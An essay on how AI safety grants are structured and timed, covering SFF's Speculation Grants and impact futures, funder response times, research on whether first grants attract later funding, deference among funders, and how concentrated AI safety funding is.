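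Other applicants lost recommended grants before the announcement. Ethan Ashkie, who runs Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), wrote in September that SFC had not facilitated some of the grants that evaluators recommended. The company says it doesn't want to support work that would predictably inflame public debate about AI, or to work with people who spread calls for violence. In the two weeks after the announcement, SFF also reduced the round's recommended total from $64.58 million to $63.13 million. Donors are entitled to change their minds about money they still hold, so a founder should wait at least for a signed agreement before telling a new employee to resign from a safe job, which is hard to undo.

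The announced amount can also be much larger than the new money. SFF recommended $276,000 for Timaeus in 2025, but $70,000 of this appears to have been a Speculation Grant that Timaeus already had. The remaining $206,000 was a pledge to match each dollar from other donors with $0.75. Timaeus would have had to raise about $275,000 to receive the full match, and would have received no new money from SFF without other donations.

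### Small steps or one large commitment

A funder can give a new team a little money and decide later whether to give more, or it can commit a large sum at the start. Suppose ten teams each want $2 million, and two of them would do excellent work. Funding all ten in full would cost $20 million. The funder could instead give each team $300,000, see how they do, and then give the best two another $1.7 million each, for a total of $6.4 million. If it picks the right two, it gets the same excellent work for about a third of the money.

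The funder will sometimes misjudge a team in the first stage. If it drops one of the two excellent teams and stops after funding the other, it has spent $4.7 million, less than a quarter of the full cost, and lost half of the good work. That is still good value when money is scarce. It looks worse when funders have plenty of money but struggle to find founders, as Coefficient says is true of most of the projects it wants, because the funder can't easily find another excellent team to spend the savings on.

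Staging also depends on what the funder can learn in nine months. That includes whether the founders hire well, finish what they start and get along with each other, but probably not whether their research reduces the risk of catastrophe. If the second grant depends on visible research results, the team may turn to quick papers and away from the harder question it was set up to answer. Staging also requires someone to monitor the team, which is easier for Coefficient's permanent staff than for SFF's changing evaluators.

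A second look can change a funder's opinion a good deal. In SFF's 2025 round, seven organizations had already received more in Speculation Grants than the evaluators later recommended. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, for example, had received $235,000, and the evaluators recommended $85,000. The research organization PIBBSS had received a Speculation Grant of $20,000, and the evaluators recommended just over $1 million, nearly all of it as a matching pledge. Most of these changes probably came from more people reading the application rather than from results in the first few months, so a funder might get some of the same benefit by getting a second opinion before paying anything.

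EA Funds has a different argument for small grants: they lead more people to try starting an organization. For most people, that means giving up a safe job for months of uncertain fundraising. According to EA Funds, whether a pilot happens often depends on a first grant of $25,000. It expects most of its grants to achieve little and a few to achieve enough to justify the rest, so it wants to make many of them and tolerate failure.

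That is convincing for a pilot that someone can run in the evenings or between jobs, but less so for someone who has to resign first, since $25,000 would fund the group in the runway example for less than three weeks. People with families, or with valuable unvested shares in an AI company, give up more by leaving and may need a year or two of guaranteed pay. If a field offers only small first grants, its founders will tend to be young, well off or already out of work.

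A short grant can also make it harder for the founder to hire. Someone who joins in month four of a ten-month grant has six months of guaranteed salary, and the founder will already be writing the next application. If the grant lasts twenty months, the same recruit has sixteen. An experienced engineer might accept a job with sixteen months of funding but refuse one with six, even at the same salary. A funder that later reviewed the team's progress would see only that it had failed to hire, not that the short grant had contributed.

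A large early grant can lock a new organization into a mistaken plan. A founder with $5 million can hire ten people for a plan that two people would have discovered was wrong, and then has to find something else for the ten to do. Planning grants are useful because they keep the team small while the plan is uncertain. Once the founders know what they are building and whom they need, the funder learns less from a short grant, and the short term does the team more harm. At that point a commitment of 18 months or longer is usually worth the extra risk, with later payments tied to a few things the funder can check, such as whether the team has made its key hires.

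## How quickly funders decide

A founder deciding when to quit a job needs to know when the money will arrive as well as how much to expect. Funders who advertise their speed usually mean the time from application to decision. The founder may also have to wait for a round to open before applying, and for the payment after the decision. Applications and interviews take up the founder's time too.

Applications for SFF's 2026 Main Round closed on April 22, and SFF published its recommendations 161 days later, on September 30. It planned to get the money to recipients by the end of the year. A group with ten months of money that faced another 161-day wait would have to reapply before the end of month five to hear back before its money ran out. A founder who thought of a project on April 23, just after the deadline, would wait about 17 months for an answer from the Main Round if SFF keeps the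 same dates in 2027.

### Promised and measured times

The table combines Manifund's figures as of November 1, 2026, with information from the funders' own pages. "Measured" times are averages that a funder reports or intervals between known dates. "Promised" times are targets and estimates.

| Program | Time to a decision | Promised or measured | Time from decision to payment |
|---|---|---|---|
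| BlueDot Rapid Grants | 5 days on average | Measured | Depends on a claim and checks |
| Falcon Fund | Under a week | Promised | Under 3 days |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | First reply within 21 days | Promised | – |
| BlueDot Seed Grants | About 4 weeks | Promised | – |
| Transformative AI Fund | 6–8 weeks, currently longer | Promised | – |
| Lightcone Commons, first round | 2 months after the deadline | Promised | About a month |
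| Coefficient Giving's open calls | Within 3 months | Promised | Median in 2024: 22 days for US nonprofits, 40 elsewhere |
| SFF Main Round, 2026 | 161 days after the deadline | Measured | Up to 3 months (planned) |

Only two of the eight decision times are measured, and the faster one is for grants that average about $3,200. According to BlueDot's *Rapid Grants*, an application takes about 15 minutes, and BlueDot pays the full amount at once after the recipient submits a claim and passes any checks. When these grants were capped at $10,000, BlueDot was aiming to decide in around five working days, according to *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants*. It has since doubled the cap without slowing down. A Seed Grant application takes about 45 minutes, and BlueDot expects to decide in four weeks, which is unsurprising because the average Seed Grant is about 25 times larger than the average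 Rapid Grant.

GTR's 21 days are harder to compare with other funders' times because its reply may be an invitation to a call rather than a decision. A founder whose proposal interests GTR could therefore wait longer for a decision than one rejected in that first reply.

The Falcon Fund's promise has some precedent. *Manifund's Falcon Fund* reports that Marcus Abramovitch had already made decisions in under a week as an AI safety regrantor, and that Manifund could then wire the money in under three days. At that speed, a founder could receive the money within ten days of applying.

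Some funders have missed their own decision dates. Schmidt Sciences promised decisions on two of its AI safety calls by summer 2026, but by November it had announced no awards from either. SFF promised its results for September and published them on the last day of the month. The grantmaking.ai team set a much tighter schedule for its $1 million round. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* promised every decision by July 28, 15 days after the priority deadline, and the round closed in July.

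The Transformative AI Fund's response time of 6–8 weeks is provisional. When EA Funds launched the fund in August, it said it would not give a response time until it was confident in one, and warned that replies would be slower in the first few months. It promised to publish measured times in a quarterly report.

The LTFF, which the new fund replaced, had a median response time of 29 days from January 2022 to April 2023, according to Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023). The mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days, probably because a few applicants waited a very long time. Bergal, who was then stepping down as chair, mainly blamed the fund's structure. Applications had grown from 211 in 2020 to 878 in the year to March 2023, while most managers worked on the fund for three to ten hours a week. Bergal had pushed for the move to year-round applications,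 which meant applicants no longer had to wait for a round. But managers could no longer plan their reading for one busy period, and they had to track a separate deadline for each application. Bergal still thought the change had helped the fund a lot, because it brought in projects that other funders never saw.

### Speculation Grants and impact futures

SFF's rounds are slow, but it can pay some applicants much sooner through Speculation Grants. About 40 people, called Speculators, have budgets averaging around $500,000. A Speculator can approve a grant alone, though SFF expects Speculators to tell each other what they decide. According to SFF, an applicant could in principle get a grant a week after asking, but decisions have no fixed deadline. Most recipients have the money within a month of approval.

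Applicants fill in the same application that the round's evaluators will read later, so they spend no less time applying this way. SFF warns them that "to get money faster, you have to provide more information, not less".

A fast grant counts toward the amount recommended in the later round. If an organization has received $50,000 and the later recommendation is $120,000, it gets another $70,000. If the recommendation is only $30,000, it gets nothing more but keeps the whole $50,000.

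SFF also uses the later round to judge the Speculator. It records each fast grant as an "impact future", which raises or lowers the Speculator's budget once the round's evaluators have assessed the grant. In SFF's example, a Speculator called Alice starts with a budget of $200,000 and recommends $50,000 for the Beta Institute, which leaves her with $150,000. The budget only limits how much she can recommend, and she never receives the money.

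In the next round, SFF uses the evaluators' curves to value each dollar that Beta received. A dollar can be worth at most $1, which is the value of the best dollar that anyone receives from Tallinn in that round. If Beta's dollars are worth 66 cents each on average, its $50,000 is worth $33,000 in what SFF calls "first dollars". If Alice is also an evaluator in that round, SFF excludes her valuations from this calculation.

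Tallinn, who pays for the program, then decides the total amount to put back into the Speculators' budgets. The software divides this amount in proportion to each grant's first-dollar value. In SFF's example, Tallinn puts back three times the combined first-dollar value of all the grants. Alice therefore gets 3 × $33,000 = $99,000, and her budget becomes $150,000 + $99,000 = $249,000.

Alice's gain depends heavily on that multiple. If Tallinn had put back only one dollar for each first dollar, she would have ended with $183,000, less than she started with. At a multiple of three, her budget grows as long as Beta's dollars are worth more than a third as much as the best dollar in the round, which is a fairly easy condition to meet.

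Speculators also compete with each other for whatever Tallinn puts back. Suppose Bob is the only other Speculator. He also started with $200,000 and gave away $50,000, but the evaluators value his grant at only $11,000. If Tallinn puts back the $100,000 that the two of them spent, Alice gets three-quarters of it and Bob gets a quarter. Her budget rises to $225,000 and his falls to $175,000. The program's total budget stays the same, but Alice controls more of it because the evaluators preferred her grant.

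This rewards Speculators for predicting what the next evaluators will like. SFF still lets Alice back a project that she expects them to dismiss, but she will have less to give afterward. It also gives founders a reason to apply early, because if an application misses a round's deadline, the Speculator who funds it has to wait for a later round to get any of the budget back.

### What the 95% figure means

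Over 95% of the applications that SFF's evaluators considered in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant. An application normally gets into a round by receiving one, so the figure leaves out nearly everyone who failed to get one and doesn't measure a founder's chance of getting a Speculation Grant.

Suppose 1,000 founders apply, Speculators fund 190 of them, and the evaluators add 10 others they want to consider anyway. Then 95% of the 200 applications in the round have a Speculation Grant, but only 19% of the founders who applied received one. These numbers are invented because calculating the real rate would require knowing how many applications attracted no Speculator. Applications that get into the round have better odds, as the 2026 Main Round considered about 200 and recommended 115 grants.

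### Lightspeed Grants and Lightcone's advances

Oliver Habryka designed the Speculation Grants system with Andrew Critch and has since reused the idea twice. In the summer of 2023, his organization, Lightcone Infrastructure, ran a round called Lightspeed Grants. The form was expected to take one or two hours, and applicants could expect an answer within 60 days. Those who explained why they were in a hurry could ask for an answer within 14 days, and SFF's Speculators made these urgent grants from their existing budgets.

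Lightspeed had planned to give away $5 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) later counted $9.62 million of Lightspeed's grants in its own total for the second half of 2023. SFF says the two rounds ran at the same time with different evaluators. Tallinn was the largest funder of both.

Lightcone Commons, Habryka's 2026 platform, has a similar system called direct grants. A funder gives someone a budget, and that person can pay a project without waiting for the next round. *Lightcone Commons* gives the example of a $10,000 grant. When the next round awards money to the same project, the first $10,000 goes back into the budget of the person who made the grant. The table applies this rule to three possible awards.

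| Next round's award | Returned to the budget | New money for the project | Project's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| $6,000 | $6,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Nothing | $0 | $0 | $10,000 |

The direct grant works like a loan that the project itself never has to repay. A grantor who picks only projects that are sure to win an award loses nothing, and those projects get part of their money sooner. For riskier projects, the grantor insures the founder against rejection. The rule alone gives grantors little reason to take such risks, because it returns at most what they paid out. Habryka therefore encourages funders to increase the budgets of grantors whose choices turn out very well, and to refund part of the cost when a project narrowly misses an award.

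More frequent rounds would let a grantor advance more money each year from the same budget. A grantor who recovers $100,000 in full every three months can advance $400,000 in a year, and one who recovers it every month can advance $1.2 million.

Habryka originally planned a round every three months, with decisions two months after each deadline. A commenter pointed out that founders would then wait between two and five months, which is slower than other major funders. Habryka replied that the wait would average about two months after the first round, and that monthly rounds, which might begin in early 2027, would cut it to two or three weeks. That will be hard to achieve, because with monthly rounds a founder would wait about two weeks on average for the next cutoff, leaving the evaluators a week at most. In the second round, Lightcone set the cutoff three weeks before the round ended.

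Direct grants could close the gap. Lightcone offered few in its first round, but it wants most successful applicants in later rounds to receive at least part of their money within one or two weeks of applying. It also imports applications that founders have already sent to Manifund or grantmaking.ai, which saves them some writing.

Fast Grants, the economist Tyler Cowen's program of quick grants for research during the Covid pandemic, partly inspired Manifund's Falcon Fund. Manifund cited the program as evidence that reviews don't have to take months. The comparison is encouraging, but scientists who wanted to study the virus usually already had a laboratory and a publication record, and a new AI safety organization may have neither.

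### Twelve days at Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving says it has simplified its approvals and shortened its investigations, which typically took one to three months. In spring 2026, staff members George Rosenfeld and Ryan Fugate led a project to speed up its grantmaking. Shorter investigations also let each grantmaker handle more grants, which matters because staff time is the main limit on Coefficient's growth.

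Coefficient approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute 12 days after the first conversation. That excludes the time it took to arrange the conversation and the time between approval and payment. If payment took 22 days, the 2024 median for a US nonprofit, the institute would have received the money about five weeks after the first conversation.

One case chosen by the funder is weak evidence of how long decisions take on average. Coefficient wrote that it had removed delays especially for grants "clearly above our bar", and a Fields Medalist who wants to recruit mathematicians is about as clear a case as it will see. Resolution, whose founders were also well known, waited six weeks for a much larger grant. A founder unknown to Coefficient should plan on the three months it promises for its open calls.

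### Which mistakes stay cheap

A funder that decides in five days will back more projects that achieve nothing than one that investigates carefully, but for small grants the losses are often less than the cost of investigating. Suppose three in ten projects achieve nothing, and an investigation that would catch all of them costs $5,000 of staff time per application. If each grant is $10,000, the funder spends $5,000 per application to save an average of $3,000. If each grant is $1 million, the same $5,000 saves an average of $300,000. Investigation starts to pay for itself at a grant size of about $17,000, or somewhat higher in practice, because no investigation catches every failure.

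EA Funds notes that people who can't get funding in time may take a safe job or start a PhD instead. A slow funder is most likely to lose applicants with good alternatives, who may well be the ones it most wanted. It may never find out, because a withdrawn application doesn't look like a failed grant. A quick rejection also does less damage than a slow one, since the founder can apply elsewhere with most of their savings left.

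A harmful project can do as much damage with a $10,000 grant as with a $1 million one. For example, a researcher could publish a cheap way to remove the safety training from a widely used model, or an inexperienced campaigner could put an important lawmaker off AI safety for years.

Letting 40 Speculators each decide alone makes it more likely that a harmful project gets funded, because only one of them has to mistake it for a good one. SFF expects Speculators to tell each other about their grants, which may prevent some of these mistakes, but only if they do so before the money is sent.

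Impact futures could encourage dangerous bets. SFF's published rules don't describe any way for a grant to count as negative, so a Speculator whose project does great harm loses only the amount of the grant. Suppose a $50,000 project has a 90% chance of doing harm and a 10% chance of turning out far better than anything else in the round. If it succeeds, its dollars set the top of the scale and every other grant counts for little by comparison, so it might receive $800,000 of a $1 million settlement. On average, the bet returns $80,000 for the $50,000 spent. Most Speculators presumably care more about the harm than about their budgets, and SFF says it may change the rules if it notices problems. Subtracting something for harmful grants would be a sensible change.

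Funders can check a proposed grant for harm within days. The FTX Future Fund's staff usually screened their regrantors' recommendations within 72 hours, and funders on Lightcone Commons can ask to review each direct grant themselves or have Lightcone's staff go through a checklist first. SFF's operating company, SFC, took a slower approach in 2026 and invited nine outside organizations to comment on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose benefits and harms were in dispute. These organizations can't block a grant, and their comments may come too late to prevent some of the harm, since nearly every application in a round has already received a Speculation Grant.

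When grants are small, a funder loses little to each fraudulent application. BlueDot has awarded $4.3 million in Rapid Grants, so if 2% of that had gone to people who made up their projects, it would have lost $86,000. A foundation could lose far more to one dishonest applicant for a large grant. But a 15-minute form is easy to fill in many times under different names, especially with AI to write the answers, and a fraudster who succeeds once has learned what works. Fraud can also lead donors to stop trusting the fund.

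Funders can guard against much of this without slowing their decisions if they check a recipient's identity and bank details after deciding but before paying. BlueDot does its checks then, and also asks for a short report within 60 days of the work ending. Lightcone gives evaluators a score from Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, with each application. None of these checks would catch someone who gives their real identity and bank details but never intends to do the work. To catch that, a funder has to call references or know the applicant.

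Many fast funders also save time by knowing the applicant. Abramovitch planned to find most of the Falcon Fund's grantees by approaching promising people, and BlueDot tells applicants that they have a better chance if they have taken one of its courses or are active in the field. A former LTFF manager, commenting on Bergal's reflections, had become skeptical of moving money mainly within existing social circles with so little supervision, and wanted funds to hire people with more time, even if they had less expertise. Such people would be slower than an insider who can decide on a familiar applicant from memory, but they might be quicker with a stranger, whose application a busy insider is likely to put off.

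## Whether a first grant brings in later funders

A first grant usually runs out within a year or so, and an organization that wants to continue then needs more funding. Many organizations get it, as Timaeus did after starting on money from Manifund's regrantors. But the first grant isn't necessarily why they raised more, since there are at least three possible explanations.

A first grant may act as *certification*, meaning that other funders think better of an organization because someone they trust approved it. It may also pay for *results*, such as a paper or a working tool, that persuade other funders directly. Or later funding may follow a first grant because of *selection*, meaning that the first funder picked founders who would have raised the money anyway.

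How much a funder should give depends partly on which explanation is right. If certification matters most, $10,000 from a respected funder could help a founder's next application nearly as much as $100,000. If results matter most, the grant has to be large enough to finish something. If the pattern is entirely due to selection, a first grant can still let an organization start sooner, but the grant won't improve its later fundraising.

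| Explanation | Two near-equal applicants, only one of which wins | Effect of approval without money | When other funders arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | The winner raises more | Positive | Soon after the announcement |
| Funded results | The winner raises more | None | Once there is work to show |
| Selection | Both raise about the same | None | At any time |

Comparing all winners with all rejected applicants can't separate these explanations, since the winners were probably better to begin with. Economists instead use regression discontinuity, which compares applicants just above and just below a funding cutoff. These applicants should be similar apart from the grant. Nobody seems to have used this method on AI safety grants, so the best evidence comes from studies of grants to small companies and academic scientists.

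### Small companies

*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) found that an early research grant from a US Department of Energy program for small firms roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital. An earlier version, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), gives the details. Officials ranked about ten applicants in each competition. A separate office then decided how many to fund, usually one or two, and the officials didn't know that number when they ranked the applicants, so winning was close to random for firms near the cutoff. A $150,000 grant, meant to cover nine months of testing, raised the chance of venture capital from 10% to 19%, and more than two-thirds of the effect came within two years.

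Selection can't explain a jump at the cutoff. Howell also tested whether winning a grant certifies a firm's quality to investors. Apart from the jump between winners and losers, firms that officials ranked higher were no more likely to raise venture capital than those ranked lower, so an investor who understood this would learn nothing about a firm's quality from its grant. Nearly all of the 30 investors she interviewed agreed. One said that the grants "have no signal value" and that he would care only if they gave a company time to prove its idea.

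Winners could also apply for a second grant of $1 million, but it had no clear effect on venture capital. If approval itself impressed investors, winning twice should have impressed them more. Of the first-round winners, 37% never applied for the second grant, and these firms were about twice as likely to have raised venture capital within two years as those that did apply. Howell concluded that the first grant worked mainly by paying for a prototype or a test, after which investors knew enough to decide whether to invest.

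She couldn't rule out certification, because her argument assumes that investors know how little the rankings predict. Investors who wrongly trusted the officials could still have been swayed. A European program allows a more direct test, because it gave some firms approval but no money. *The Causal Effects of R&D Grants* (Santoleri, Mina and colleagues, 2022) examines 14,904 applications for grants averaging €1.6 million. Winning raised a firm's chance of later private investment by 7 to 12 percentage points, in a sample where the average was 4%. Firms that the experts judged worthy but the budget couldn't cover received a "Seal of Excellence" to show to other investors. They did no better than firms ranked just below them that received neither the money nor the seal.

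The seal was a fairly weak distinction, since about 36% of applicants in an average competition earned one. A grant that goes to one applicant in twenty might influence later funders more. Some earlier evidence also supports certification. *Biomedical Academic Entrepreneurship Through the SBIR Program* (Toole and Czarnitzki, 2005) found that US biomedical firms that completed the larger second grant were more likely to raise venture capital. But these firms had also done the funded work, and the results of that work could explain the finding equally well.

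First grants seem to do more than later ones. In *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019), the initial grant increased firms' employment by about 19%, and the effects were larger for younger firms. The effect on patents, weighted by citations, shrank by a fifth with each previous grant. A first grant can also be too small. The European program once offered €50,000 grants for early tests of an idea, and Santoleri and colleagues found that they didn't improve firms' performance.

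Certification probably matters more in AI safety than these studies suggest. An investor can see whether a prototype generates power, but a grantmaker often can't tell whether a paper has reduced the risk of catastrophe. AI safety grantmakers also know one another and respect one another's judgment, whereas a venture capitalist has little reason to trust an energy official's opinion of a startup.

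### Young scientists

Academic reviewers are more like AI safety grantmakers, because they too judge people on their record and promise. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) follows recent PhDs who applied for a €250,000 Dutch grant and compares the lowest-ranked winners with the highest-ranked losers.

| Outcome | Just missed the grant | Just won it |
|---|---|---|
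| Later applied for the midcareer grant | 40% | 59% |
| Later won the midcareer grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor by 2018 | 19% | 28% |

After eight years, applicants who narrowly won a first grant had raised about €180,000 more than those who narrowly lost, not counting that grant. Yet winning made no visible difference to how much they published or how often others cited them. The results of the funded work are therefore a poor explanation for the gap, unless the grant gave winners time to write better proposals. Certification is a better explanation, since later reviewers often know which grants an applicant has held.

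The table also suggests a reason unrelated to reviewers' opinions, which is that many of the losers stopped applying. Among those who did apply for the midcareer grant, about 25% of the narrow losers and 44% of the narrow winners succeeded. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their 25% success rate, about 15% of them would have won instead of 10%. The difference in application rates accounts for 5 to 8 of the 16 percentage points between the groups, depending on the order of the calculation.

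The Dutch program is the main source of money for young scientists in the Netherlands, so missing its grant probably limits later opportunities more than a rejection by one funder among several would. The gap between winners and losers may be much smaller elsewhere. A UK study, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, found a similar pattern overall. Winners later raised more research income but otherwise had much the same academic output, though women who won gained more citations and influence than women who didn't.

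*Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) reached an apparently opposite conclusion, that scientists who narrowly missed a grant and persevered later published more influential papers than those who narrowly won one. The study attributes part of this to the setback itself. But it compares people who stayed, and a rejection may drive out everyone except the most able or determined. The result would be a poor reason for a funder to think that turning down a promising founder helps the founder.

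### Apollo Research's money in order

Apollo Research's early funding is easier to trace than most. The dates and amounts in the table come mainly from Manifund and two grant records, Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research* and Good Ventures' *Apollo Research*. Manifund estimated that Apollo had received about $2 million in total from Open Philanthropy and SFF before Manifund's own regrants. SFF's share in the table is that total minus Open Philanthropy's grant.

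| Date | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | $30,103, as a career grant to the founder | LTFF |
| By the launch in May 2023 | Undisclosed "starter funding" | Undisclosed |
| June 2023 | $1,535,480 | Open Philanthropy |
| 2023, before the regrants | Roughly $0.5M | SFF |
| August–December 2023 | $335,000 | Three Manifund regrantors |
| May 2024 | $2,178,700 | Open Philanthropy |
| January 2026 | About $20M (Manifund's estimate) | Investors in the new company |

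Most of the Manifund money reached Apollo in a single payment of $310,249, according to Manifund's payment record.

Manifund's regrantors can't have attracted Open Philanthropy's or SFF's first grants to Apollo, because those grants came earlier. Certification is also an unlikely reason for Open Philanthropy's second grant, because the foundation had its own view of Apollo by then.

The sequence also fits more than one explanation. By the time investors arrived, Apollo had built early tests for scheming, in which an AI model secretly pursues its own goals, and had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. This suggests that the early grants paid for work that attracted later funders. But Apollo launched with eight people, which suggests that it could have raised money elsewhere. In Manifund's *Apollo Research*, the team predicted that it would grow to 15–30 people by the following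 June if it had the funds. The regrants may have helped it hire sooner without changing which funders came later. To know, one would need to see how Apollo would have done without the regrants, or how a very similar group did after narrowly missing out on funding.

Manifund chose its list of successes in hindsight, and the other organizations on it differ in how well the first grant's results could explain later funding. Neuronpedia later raised money from SFF, the LTFF and others, but its first grant was only $2,500, too little to have paid for much of the work those funders saw. ChinaTalk was running on about $35,000 a year when regrantors gave it $38,000, which let its founder do less paid consulting and more reporting. That additional reporting could plausibly explain its later funding, which came from Coefficient Giving and Macroscopic, among others.

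SFF could come closer to an answer than anyone else because it has its evaluators' curves for every round. It could use them to identify organizations that narrowly received or narrowly missed a grant, then compare what the two groups raised over the next three years. This would be better evidence than a list of successes, but rougher than Howell's comparison because SFF funds only about 100 organizations a year, the amounts vary continuously, and most of the organizations that miss out have already had a Speculation Grant.

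### How funders pass on their judgments

Some funders try to use their support for an organization to attract money from others. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) introduced matching pledges in 2025 to encourage other donors and make organizations less dependent on SFF. The pledges made up over a quarter of the money it recommended that year, $9.7 million of $34.3 million.

Other donors can infer from a matching pledge that SFF's evaluators liked the organization, but the match also makes their own donations go further. If SFF adds a dollar for every dollar from elsewhere, a donor who gives $10,000 brings the organization $20,000. The donor may give for that reason without thinking any better of the organization. An organization that collects its full match has therefore shown that it can raise money, but its other donors may not have examined its work. If those donors would have given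 anyway, the pledge brought in no new outside money.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) drew up its 2025 list of further opportunities for other donors by rerunning its calculation with an extra $5 million and an extra $15 million, leaving small additions off the list. METR would have received another $220,000 in the smaller case and $1.21 million in the larger one. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI isn't among the round's published grants, but it would have received $360,000 of the extra $5 million. Without the list, outsiders could easily have taken its absence for a rejection. SFF asks donors who make a significant contribution after reading the list to get in touch, and their responses could eventually show whether this kind of certification brings in donations.

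Shared applications give later funders more evidence and less opinion than an endorsement does. Because Lightcone Commons imports applications from other funders, including Manifund, its evaluators can read a founder's plan without first learning another funder's decision. This is better for an organization whose work is strong but whose first supporter is weak. Sharing applications also helps with the problem that Bol and colleagues found, because a founder discouraged by one rejection doesn't have to write another application.

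When BlueDot Impact introduces a founder to Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker there may know little about the founder except that BlueDot thought the meeting worthwhile. BlueDot risks some of its reputation with each introduction, so its introductions carry more weight if it makes few of them. The grantmaker still has to read the founder's work, which gives the founder a chance to persuade someone new instead of relying on BlueDot's approval.

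### Rejections and lapsed renewals

If a grant can certify an organization, the lack of one can count against it. The energy program that Howell studied avoids this by keeping the names of losing firms secret, so investors can't tell whether a firm lost or never applied. AI safety is a much smaller field. A grantmaker who hears about a two-year-old evaluation group with no money from Coefficient Giving will probably wonder why, and may ask a colleague there.

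A funder's rejection is often weak evidence about a group's quality. The funder may have said no because it lacked staff to investigate, because the topic fell outside its strategy, or because it expected others to pay. A rejection is good evidence only if the funder examined the work properly, and outsiders rarely know whether it did.

Ended renewals are more visible. In October 2023, Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety $1,866,559 as an "exit grant", enough for about a year's operations, according to Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety*. The grant record gives no reason for ending the support. A year of money gives an organization time to find other funders, but those funders can also see from the label that a funder who knew the organization well has stopped supporting it. In 2025, SFF's evaluators still recommended $289,000 for the center, which already had a larger Speculation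 Grant, and would have added $90,000 with a bigger budget.

Funders could prevent some mistaken inferences by giving reasons for their decisions. SFF did so when it withdrew its recommendation for John Wentworth, citing his public statements. Another funder may or may not share that objection, but it has no reason to think worse of his research. Bol and colleagues suggest telling rejected applicants how close they came to the cutoff, so that those who narrowly missed don't give up. A founder could also show such a note to the next funder, and writing it would take the first funder almost no effort.

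### Three grants, one evaluation

Deference, in which a funder relies on another's judgment instead of forming its own, can make weak evidence look strong. Suppose 20% of new organizations in some area are strong and the rest are weak. A funder that evaluates carefully approves 60% of the strong ones and 20% of the weak ones, and it funds every organization it approves.

Before any grant, the odds that an organization is strong are 1 to 4. A strong organization is three times as likely to get a grant as a weak one, so a grant triples the odds to 3 to 4, or a 43% chance. Two more grants from funders that did their own evaluations would each triple the odds again, bringing them to 27 to 4, or an 87% chance.

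Now suppose the other two funders simply copy the first. They will make their grants whether the organization is strong or weak, so those grants add no evidence, and the chance that it is strong stays at 43%. An observer who treated the three grants as independent judgments would be far too confident in the organization.

| What has happened | Chance that the organization is strong |
|---|---|
| No decisions yet | 20% |
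| One grant | 43% |
| Three grants, each after its own evaluation | 87% |
| Three grants, two of them decided by copying half the time | 57% |
| Three grants, two of them always copies | 43% |
| One rejection | 11% |
| Three rejections, each after its own evaluation | 3% |
| Three rejections, two of them always copies | 11% |

In the half-copying case, each later funder is equally likely to copy the first funder or do its own evaluation. After the first grant, it approves 80% of strong organizations and 60% of weak ones, so its grant multiplies the odds that an organization is strong by only four-thirds.

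Copying also makes mistakes more harmful. When the three funders evaluate separately, a weak organization gets all three grants less than 1% of the time, and all three funders reject a strong one about 6% of the time. If two of them always copy the first, those figures rise to 20% and 40%. A good founder who makes a bad first impression may then be unable to get a grant, however many funders there are.

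Later funders usually rely partly on earlier funders' decisions and partly on their own judgment, and outsiders can't easily tell how much on each. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support to Scale Frontier AI* (2026) names five principal supporters and calls their combined support a "strong vote of confidence". These funders could read more than three years of FAR.AI's published research, so they may well have judged it independently. A three-month-old group has less work to read, so funders are more tempted to follow an earlier funder, as two of Timaeus's regrantors partly did.

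A funder with ten spare hours a month may be right to follow someone who knows the founders well, and a grant made this way still pays salaries. But it does harm when the next funder counts it as new evidence about the organization. Funders could prevent much of this by writing down their own view before they ask who else has given, and by publishing a sentence on how far they relied on someone else. If a founder has one enthusiastic supporter, other funders may then give more weight to a small grant from a skeptic who has read the work than to a larger one from the supporter's friends.

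## What happens when few donors supply most early money

When funders copy one another, an organization receives more grants than independent judgments. Even funders that evaluate applicants themselves may not judge independently if they spend the same donor's money. A founder may apply to three such funders and find that all three depend on what that donor is willing to support.

### Coefficient's share and Moskovitz's

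Coefficient Giving gave about 72% of the AI safety funding that Manifund lists for 2025, or $409 million of $566 million. For 2026, its expected share is 54%, or $1 billion of $1.85 billion.

Both shares are rough. The 2025 total leaves out the Astralis Foundation, which raised and paid out more than $30 million in its first 18 months. Adding $30 million would cut Coefficient's share to 69%. The $1 billion for 2026 is for catastrophic risks in general, and if a fifth of it went to risks other than AI, Coefficient's share would be 48%. But $650 million of the 2026 total is estimates, targets and upper limits for the OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis. If those four gave only half that much, Coefficient's share would rise to 65%.

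Double counting matters much less. Suppose Coefficient paid for all $11 million of BlueDot Impact's grants in 2026. Removing that $11 million, along with the LTFF's $2 million for Lightcone Commons and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund's grants through Manifund, would raise Coefficient's share by only half a percentage point.

Counting donors gives a slightly higher figure. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna supply most of Coefficient's money, and Moskovitz also put $29 million into SFF's 2026 round and offered about $5 million for the first round at Lightcone Commons. If all of Coefficient's money came from the couple, they would provide about 56% of the 2026 total. The true figure is lower because other donors also fund grants that Coefficient recommends. Oliver Habryka estimated in *lukeprog's quick takes* that the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, made about 95% of the gifts Coefficient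 influenced in 2024. Luke Muehlhauser, who started that discussion and leads Coefficient's AI governance and policy team, disputed the estimate. At 95%, the couple's share for 2026 would be about 53%.

That is well below the 2025 figure, although their money now reaches founders through more funders. Jaan Tallinn was SFF's only donor until 2026.

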